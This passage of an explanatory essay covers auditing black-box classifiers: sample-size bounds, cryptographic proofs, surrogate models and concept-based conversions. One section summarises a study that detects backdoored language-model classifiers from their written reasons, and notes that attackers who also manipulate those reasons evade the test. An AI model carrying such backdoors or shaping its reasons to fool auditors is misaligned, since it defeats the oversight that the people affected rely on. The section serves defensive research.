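1. The auditor chooses γ, for example 20%.
2. The auditor draws cases at random from the population.
3. The owner returns a decision and an explanation for each case.
4. The auditor splits the cases into two groups. For each explanation in the first group, the auditor finds the cases in the second group that fall inside its region, and counts how many the rule gets wrong.
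5. The auditor reports the share of explanations that exceed the limit.

The auditor never sees the model and doesn't choose the inputs. A consumer group is in roughly this position when it has only letters explaining decisions to the people affected.

For example, the third bank might tell Ana that, among applicants with debt ratios from 0.45 to 0.55 and six to eighteen months in their jobs, it refuses everyone whose debt ratio is above 0.46. If this region covers 2% of applicants, about 20 of 1,000 other applicants will fall inside it, and if the rule is wrong about three of them, the estimated local loss is 15%. If the region covered only 0.01% of applicants, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 fell inside it. In that case, the letters would contain no evidence against the rule even if the bank had made it up.

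### How much data an audit needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem affects every possible auditor. For nearly any population and any small locality λ, there is a classifier with a set of explanations that the auditor will misjudge at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases exceeds

c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c and k are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the requirement grows roughly as 1/λ. The proof needs only simple explanations, in the form of boxes where the rule always predicts the same label.

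They also prove that the audit described above succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. ε₂ is the permitted error in the reported share, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the limit γ. This also grows as 1/λ, so locality largely determines the difficulty of the audit.

Suppose γ is 20% and ε₁ is 0.5, so the auditor must distinguish local losses below 10% from those above 30%. The second term is then 100/λ. If ε₂ is 0.05, the first term adds only 400 cases.

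| Locality | Cases needed to expect one inside the region | Second term of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 100 billion |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple example that produces the result in the last row. The data lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. The classifier labels points on the inner and outer spheres +1 and points on the middle one −1. An explanation consists of a ball around a point and a flat boundary that separates the two labels inside the ball.

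A large ball contains curved pieces of the spheres that no flat boundary can separate well, while a ball small enough to avoid the curvature covers very little of the data. For any point on the outer sphere, the explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Largest share that an accurate explanation can cover |
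|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion |

Every extra dimension divides the share by three. Twenty features are common in a credit dataset, and a small photograph has thousands of pixels.

### Where an audit can still succeed

The lower bound is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some classifiers and explanations defeat the auditor. Its proof uses data points on concentric spheres, and real applicants' data isn't arranged that way. The bound also doesn't apply to tables in which every feature takes only a few fixed values. Model A distinguishes only eight kinds of applicant, so an auditor will soon find others of the same kind as Ana.

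Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, because the method is designed to cover as many cases as possible. The lowest average coverage in the tests by Ribeiro and colleagues was 1% of cases. If every anchor covered at least that much, the second term in the example above would be 10,000 cases, which a regulator could obtain from a large lender. But locality depends on the smallest region, and some anchors may cover far less than the average. An auditor's report could separate the explanations that passed from those with too few cases to check.

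It would help even more if the auditor could submit invented applications, because the auditor could then place as many as necessary inside a region. To test the claim that Ben's short time in the job caused his refusal, the auditor could resubmit his application with three years in the job. Model B would refuse it again, so one query would disprove the explanation. This works less well for images, because realistic images are hard to invent. The image version of anchors superimposes part of one picture on others, so its regions contain almost no real photographs.

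A low local loss doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

### Checking the written reasons of language models

A language model that classifies texts can also write a reason for each answer, so an auditor can check the reasons as well as the answers. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use such reasons to look for backdoors. A classifier has a backdoor if someone has trained it to give a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger appears in the text. It classifies all other texts normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

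In their main test, Groundedness Drift, they ask the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measure whether the summary comes from the text. One score is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the text. The other is the summary's similarity to the closest clause in the text. The drift is 1 minus the higher of these scores. If four of the five meaningful words in a summary of Carla's letter also appear in the letter, the drift is at most 0.2. A summary about something that isn't in her letter would have a drift close to 1.

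The auditor first runs the test on 256 ordinary texts without triggers and sets a threshold for each predicted label, aiming to flag at most 5% of ordinary texts. Liu and Zou tried this on two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, using five datasets and four kinds of trigger. The table shows the share of texts with triggers that got the attacker's label and still passed the test, given as a range across the four kinds of trigger.

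| Dataset | Missed, Qwen2.5-7B | Missed, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0–0.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 1.3–1.9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 1.2–50.3% | 1.0% |

The test, which compares the model's reason with the text, missed fewer than 2% of these texts in 37 of the 40 combinations. It never flagged more than 3.7% of ordinary texts. A rival test, which checks whether the model's reason supports its label, missed at least 42% in every combination.

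The test performed worst on one kind of trigger in Qwen's news classifier, where it missed half of the texts and had an AUC of 0.749. On Mistral, with the same kind of trigger and dataset, the AUC was 0.996. The test's reliability therefore depends on how a particular model writes its reasons, and results on two small models from 2024 or earlier may not hold for newer ones.

Groundedness Drift works less well when an attacker also manipulates the reasons. In a separate experiment on Qwen's news classifier, its AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, about as good as guessing. Liu and Zou then added a second test for texts that pass the first. They ask the model for exact quotations that support its label, and have it classify the quotations alone, the text without them, and separate parts of the text.

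The second test raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67. With false alarms limited to 10%, it missed 46–63% of texts, down from 69–92%. This miss rate is still too high for automatic screening, and it is high partly because the test relies on the suspect model to evaluate its own evidence. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates", and recommend using the tests to select cases for human review.

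### Larger regions and trusted inspectors

An owner can make explanations easier to check by having each one cover a larger region. A regulator could require lenders to state each explanation's region and the share of applicants it covers. However, a rule for a larger region usually has to be more complicated or less accurate. A rule that covers only Ben is always accurate but gives no information beyond his refusal, while an accurate rule that covers everyone could replace the classifier.

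Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, for complex data with many features, the only option is inspection by a third party with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. Applicants would have to trust this third party, which would also have to confirm that the bank uses the model it inspected for real decisions.

Special hardware can help with that confirmation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the processor can sign a report identifying the software loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running whole audits this way and publishing the signed reports so third parties can check them. The bank can keep its model secret, but everyone has to trust the hardware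 manufacturer, and the signature doesn't show whether the model is fair.

If the auditor mainly needs averages, such as accuracy or the gap in approval rates between groups, an untrusted owner can do much of the evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple version in which the owner evaluates a large sample and the auditor rechecks a small part of it. If the owner evaluates 2,500 cases, it has to falsify at least 50 of them to shift the average of yes-or-no results by two percentage points. An auditor who rechecks 150 of the cases at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified result.

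This saves a lot of money when each evaluation needs an expert. But Couteau and colleagues prove that, when the data have to come from the real world, the auditor still needs about as many fresh cases as before. They assume that the auditor collects the data after training and that the owner doesn't change the model during the audit.

### Proving that an explanation came from a particular model

Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two standard tools. The first is a *commitment*, a short code that the owner publishes. It reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the owner can't later claim that it belongs to different weights. The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone verify that a calculation on secret data is correct without seeing the data.

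ExpProof applies them to LIME:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The model's architecture is public, and the bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. The bank also commits to a random number. Each applicant sends another one, and the two together determine which altered copies of the application LIME will use. Neither side can pick copies that suit it.
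3. The bank calculates the prediction and the explanation. It then produces a proof that the committed model gave the outputs for all the copies, and that the linear model fits those outputs almost as well as possible.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

This prevents the bank from explaining one model while using another to make decisions. If the bank applied its postcode rule outside the committed model, the model would predict an approval for Ben, and he could see that this contradicted his refusal.

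For small neural networks, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes long. An applicant can therefore check a proof easily, but the bank would need up to 250 hours to produce proofs for 10,000 refusals one after another. A version that first searches for the nearest point with a different prediction and then explains the model there took about 4.9 minutes per proof.

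These networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 altered copies. Converting the weights into a form the proof software accepts also reduced accuracy by about 1%. Larger models are much harder to handle. In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) proved a heat-map explanation for a network with just 463 parameters that compares satellite images. Combining the proofs of the network's predictions took 7,950 seconds of processor time and required a 35-gigabyte key, although calculating the heat map took only about 4 seconds. Checking the combined proof took less than half a second.

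*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extends proofs of predictions to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, but states that these proofs need a lot of computing power. A LIME explanation would require a proof for every altered copy of the input, so for now this approach suits small models best.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, not that LIME describes the model well or reveals how the model treats other applicants. Yadav and colleagues also warn that an owner could train and commit to a biased model whose explanations look harmless, which the proof wouldn't detect. They say that preventing this requires a proof of training.

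*ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, showing that a committed model came from a committed dataset and a stated training algorithm. The dataset remains secret, so outsiders still can't tell whether it was suitable. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) address the related question of how a prediction would change if the owner trained the model on different data. The owner does most of the calculation, but the person checking it has to retrain the model, which an inspector might be able to do but a loan applicant couldn't. The number of retraining runs doesn't grow with the dataset.

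### Claims that a model is explainable by design

If the second bank announces that it uses Model A's points table and publishes the table, Ben can calculate that he has 5 points, one more than he needs, and see that the bank broke its own rule. The table also covers every applicant, so an auditor can check any decision against it. The two models disagree on 1.5% of applicants, so a random sample of 300 decisions has about a 99% chance of including at least one that contradicts the table. If the auditor finds none, the bank might still be using another model, but one that rarely disagrees with the table.

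If the bank instead keeps the table secret and tells each applicant only that its model is transparent and how many points they got, Ben can't recalculate his score or find out whether the bank used it to decide. Explainability by design connects an explanation to the model that produced it, but Ben needs to know whether that model also made his decision. Until he can check this, he has no more reason to trust the points than a post-hoc explanation from the same bank.

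Registering the model with an independent body would only partly solve this. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which describes a system that permanently records a fraud detector's explanations, notes that a permanent record doesn't show that the owner calculated the prediction honestly. It considers trusted hardware the strongest available fix, though this typically slows tree-based models by 10% to 30%. A proof like ExpProof's could also show that the prediction came from the registered model. This should take much less computation for a points table, which needs one short sum instead of hundreds of predictions from a neural network.

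## Imitating or converting an external model into a transparent one

An auditor who doubts the owner's explanations can try to turn the model into something readable. With query access, the auditor can train a transparent surrogate on the model's outputs. Someone with access to the weights can also add named concepts to a trained network or convert its layers.

| Route | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
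| Train a transparent surrogate | Queries, or a file of recorded outputs | A separate classifier |
| Merge an ensemble of trees into one tree | The trees themselves | A classifier with identical outputs |
| Add a layer of concepts | Weights, and examples of each concept | The same network with a new final step |
| Convert layers to B-cos form | Weights, training data and computing power | A retrained network |

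The new model's value depends on which model is used to make decisions afterwards. If a bank switches to the new model, that model becomes the classifier and its explanations are exact. If the bank keeps using the old model, the new one provides only post-hoc explanations, which can be wrong wherever the two models work differently. Only the owner can make the switch, so an outsider's surrogate of Model B can only explain it post hoc.

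### Training a surrogate on a model's outputs

To build a surrogate, an auditor submits inputs to the external model, records the outputs, and trains a simple model to predict those outputs instead of the true labels. The auditor then measures fidelity on inputs the surrogate wasn't trained on.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules by simulated evolution. The program scores 100 sets of if-then rules by how often they match a neural network, then combines and mutates the better ones for 200 generations. On three medical datasets, the resulting rule sets had between 39 and 197 conditions on average. When the score also favored shorter rule sets, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14, and accuracy on ordinary cases changed by at most 0.023.

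An outsider rarely has the training data, so Kodavanti and colleagues also tried random inputs, drawn between each feature's lowest and highest value. This lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by 0.007 to 0.075. Random inputs include combinations that no patient would have, and the rules must imitate the network on those too.

These figures measure accuracy against real diagnoses, not fidelity to the network. On breast cancer cases with extreme values, one group of rule sets was 90.9% accurate and the network 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases. The higher accuracy is useful to a hospital that wants to replace the network, but the disagreement makes the rules a poor explanation of the network.

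State and colleagues report the fidelity of REASONX's decision trees, meaning how often they agree with the black-box models they imitate. For trees at most three tests deep, fidelity ranged from 76.7% on a German credit dataset to 98.3% on GiveMeSomeCredit. On the Adult dataset, allowing five tests instead of three raised fidelity from 92.1% to 94.8%, but the average number of contrastive rules per person rose from about 4 to 14. REASONX can return no answer when the tree and the black-box model disagree about a case, which seems better than explaining a decision the model didn't make.

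A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If a model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%.

A language model can now write the surrogate. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict what happens to stroke patients. GPT-6 Astra's formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula designed by an analyst. But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so few doctors would read them. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%, so queries seem to be enough for imitating models of this size.

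Liu and Yang had also planted an error in 24 of the models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for those kinds of error found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small. An auditor should therefore test each reported problem on the original model.

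A surrogate can reproduce some models exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that merges a random forest or a boosted ensemble into a single decision tree with the same output for every input. However, the method requires access to the ensemble's individual trees, and the smallest equivalent tree may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard.

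### What a high fidelity can hide

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out. In *AtomEx* (2026), for example, surrogates matched an image classifier's decisions about 99% of the time, but most of the test images had nothing to do with the class in question. Among the rejected images closest to the classifier's boundary, agreement was only 51% to 80%, although there were just 18 such images. When a surrogate accepts an image that the classifier rejects, the explanation describes the surrogate's mistake.

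The errors can also fall mainly on one group of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measures this as

gap = overall fidelity − fidelity in the group with the lowest fidelity

In one study, researchers trained additive models and small trees to imitate classifiers on four datasets, and measured how closely the imitations matched the classifiers for different groups of people. The gap between groups ranged from 0 to 13.5 percentage points. It was largest across racial groups, for a neural network that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. Training the trees on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably reduce the gap. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the smallest, so an auditor has to check every group.

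Two models that give the same answer may rely on different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can study an open language model to understand a closed one. They gave 11 models the same yes-or-no questions, then removed one sentence at a time from each prompt. For the median pair, one model's log-odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences from one model's prompts accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. The difference shrank when the researchers separated questions whose true answer was yes from those whose answer was no, and it reversed for questions both models answered correctly. Nobody had trained these models to imitate one another, so a surrogate trained to imitate its target might do better. An auditor can test a surrogate the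 same way, by changing a feature and comparing the surrogate's response with the original model's.

### How a surrogate of Model B hides the postcode rule

Suppose the second bank extends its postcode rule until 12% of applicants live in excluded postcodes. Model A would approve half of these applicants, so the rule now reverses 6% of all decisions.

An auditor trains a surrogate on Model B's decisions using the payment record, the debt ratio and the time in the job. Suppose the postcodes are spread evenly across the eight kinds of applicant that these three conditions allow. Model B approves 88% of the applicants who have enough points and refuses everyone else, so the best the surrogate can do is to approve everyone with enough points. The auditor has rebuilt Model A. For 1,000 applicants, the results are:

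| Postcode | Applicants | Model B approves | Surrogate approves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 880 | 440 | 440 | 100% |
| Excluded | 120 | 0 | 60 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 440 | 500 | 94% |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 94%, while refusing everyone would match only 56% of Model B's decisions. However, the surrogate can't contain the incoherent pairs it was built to find, because it never receives the postcode. If the auditor tests twins on Model B itself, a random pair conflicts with a probability of 0.5 × 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or 10.6%, so 42 pairs give a 99% chance of finding a conflict. Testing any number of pairs on the surrogate would find none.

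The surrogate's explanations are wrong for more people than the 6% on whom the two models disagree. Suppose Ana applies to Model B from an excluded postcode. Both models refuse her, so she counts as a match. According to the surrogate's counterfactual, she would be accepted if she cut her debt ratio to 0.39, but Model B would still refuse her. The same is true of all 60 people in excluded postcodes whom both models refuse. The surrogate therefore misdescribes how Model B treats 120 applicants, these 60 plus the 60 on whom the models disagree.

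If the second bank replaced Model B with the surrogate, the same property would be a benefit. The postcode rule would disappear, 60 more of every 1,000 applicants would get loans, and the explanations would be correct.

Adding postcode to the surrogate's features helps, but simplifying the surrogate can remove it again. With a penalty of 0.02 for each rule, a training program would keep a postcode rule that corrects 6% of decisions but drop one that corrects 1.5%, the share that the bank's original rule reversed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* says more generally that a surrogate for a whole model can smooth away distinct patterns of behaviour, and the 2026 review advises flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

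### Looking at the disagreements

The 60 disagreements contain the evidence that the surrogate lacks. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, describe a way to summarise where two classifiers differ. They designed it for successive versions of one model, but it also works for a model and its surrogate. An auditor could use it like this:

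1. Train the surrogate on the permitted features only.
2. Run both models on a fresh set of applications and label each one 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree.
3. Train a small decision tree to predict that label from every available feature, including the forbidden ones.
4. Turn each branch that predicts a disagreement into a rule.
5. Resubmit the disagreements to Model B, keeping the permitted features and taking the rest from other applicants.

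In this example, step 4 should produce a rule that lists the excluded postcodes and requires enough points for a loan. If a swap in step 5 changes the decision, the auditor has an incoherent pair, which proves that Model B uses something outside the list. If several swaps change nothing, the surrogate is probably too simple and has missed how Model B uses a permitted feature. Each swap has an 88% chance of changing the decision, compared with 10.6% for a random pair.

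Where a disagreement occurs is another clue to its cause. An approximate surrogate mostly makes mistakes near the boundary, for example by putting the debt threshold at 0.41 instead of 0.40. Dina has the maximum of 6 points, so a misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain a refusal in her case.

Rida and colleagues tested the method on electricity data by altering part of the data and retraining a random forest. After an abrupt change, about eight rules found 82% of the disagreements, and 86% of the cases they flagged were real disagreements. After slight random noise, two rules found only 25%. Each rule in both tests had to cover at least 1% of the training cases. With a minimum of 10%, the method found no rules for the noise. An auditor of Model B would therefore need a minimum well below 6%.

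### Surrogates from recorded decisions

An auditor who can't query a model can train a surrogate on its past scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trains one additive model to predict the recorded scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then compares the two models' curves. It deliberately includes features that the original model isn't supposed to use.

The surrogate approach worked well on two models with known features. For a points table about weapon searches, the surrogate recovered the correct 3, 1 and 1 points and gave every other feature 0. For a Chicago police score, the surrogate gave no weight to the eight features that the police said they didn't use, including race and sex.

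The COMPAS results were harder to interpret. The surrogate assigned more risk to African American defendants than the rearrest records supported, but race may have been a proxy for features missing from the data. Tan and colleagues offer a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the two additive models should make their largest errors on the same people.

That test couldn't detect Model B's postcode rule, because the bank has no repayment records for the people the rule excludes. If the file includes postcodes, the auditor can still look for disagreements there, but can't confirm them by resubmitting applications.

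### Adding concepts to a trained network

Someone who holds a network's weights can rebuild its last step around named concepts, without the full retraining that an ordinary concept bottleneck needs. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect images that show a concept and images that don't. They used 50 pairs for each concept, and the images needn't come from the network's training data.
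2. Run the images through the network and take its internal values, f(x), from just before the final layer. Fit a flat boundary between the two sets of values. The direction at right angles to this boundary, c, represents the concept.
3. Calculate the concept's value for a new image as f(x)·c / ‖c‖². If f(x) is (3, 1) and c is (2, 0), the value is 6/4 = 1.5.
4. Keep the network fixed and train a sparse linear model to predict the label from the concept values.

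If no labelled images are available, a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same way, can produce the direction from the concept's name. The last column below shows the results after adding a second linear model that uses all the internal values to correct the first one's errors. The scores are accuracy for photographs and birds, and AUC for skin lesions.

| Task | Original | Concepts only | With correction |
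|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that eight concepts were enough to match the original model on both skin datasets. This is fair for HAM10000 but not for ISIC, where the loss was 0.085. The correction recovers most of the accuracy by using information that nobody has named, which *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes as a loss of faithfulness.

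The linear model in step 4 learns from true labels, so the result is a new classifier for the same task. A developer who wanted to describe the original model would have to train the linear model on the original model's outputs and report the fidelity.

The concept values also need their own test. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) confirms that accurate labels don't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for a network trained with the concepts, but 0.72 when the researchers tried to recover the concepts from a network trained without them. Even a well-recovered concept may play no part in the original model's decisions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) works in the reverse order, first extracting patterns from the network's internal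 values and then having a language model name them.

### Converting a trained network to B-cos form

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert an ordinary image network instead of training a B-cos network from the start:

1. Give the network six colour channels instead of three, adding the inverse of red, green and blue. Halve the first layer's weights for the old channels and use the negatives of those halves for the new ones. The outputs stay the same.
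2. Set every offset to zero, as B-cos networks require.
3. Raise B from 1 to 2.
4. Train the network further on its original task, because steps 2 and 3 change its outputs.

One test of the explanations placed several images in a grid and measured how much of the explanation for a class fell on the correct image. For ResNet-18, a small network, this share rose from 21% to 88%. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet for some of the 12 networks.

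| Network | Original | B-cos from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Converted networks were more accurate than the originals in five of the 12 cases, perhaps partly because of the extra training. On average, conversion was about five times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy. But the most accurate original lost 3.6 percentage points when converted, so a developer with a strong network may lose more accuracy by converting it.

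The explanations describe only the converted network, which may classify individual images differently from the original even when the two are about equally accurate. *B-cos LM* (2025) adapts the conversion to language models, which need a different procedure.

### When to accept a conversion

I would treat a conversion as finished only when its developer has reported three things.

The developer should set a minimum acceptable fidelity in advance and report fidelity for every group large enough to measure, including groups defined by features that the new model doesn't use. In the Model B example, the surrogate would meet a 90% minimum overall but fail it when postcode groups are checked separately, because its fidelity is 50% in at least one group. Estimates for small groups are uncertain. For a group of 120 people with a measured fidelity of 95%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage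 points.

Someone should review the cases where the two models disagree, or a random sample if there are thousands, and record a cause for each. Disagreements caused by misplaced thresholds may be tolerable. If the new model is supposed to describe the old one, the description must include any disagreement caused by a forbidden feature, however rare. If the new model will replace the old one, reviewers can see which people will get different decisions and judge whether they should.

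Whether the surrogate's explanation applies to a decision depends on which model made it. In an honest notice, the auditor would tell Ben that Model B refused him but the surrogate would have approved him, so the surrogate's explanation doesn't apply to his case. If the bank says it has switched to the surrogate, an auditor can check new decisions against it, as with any published points table.
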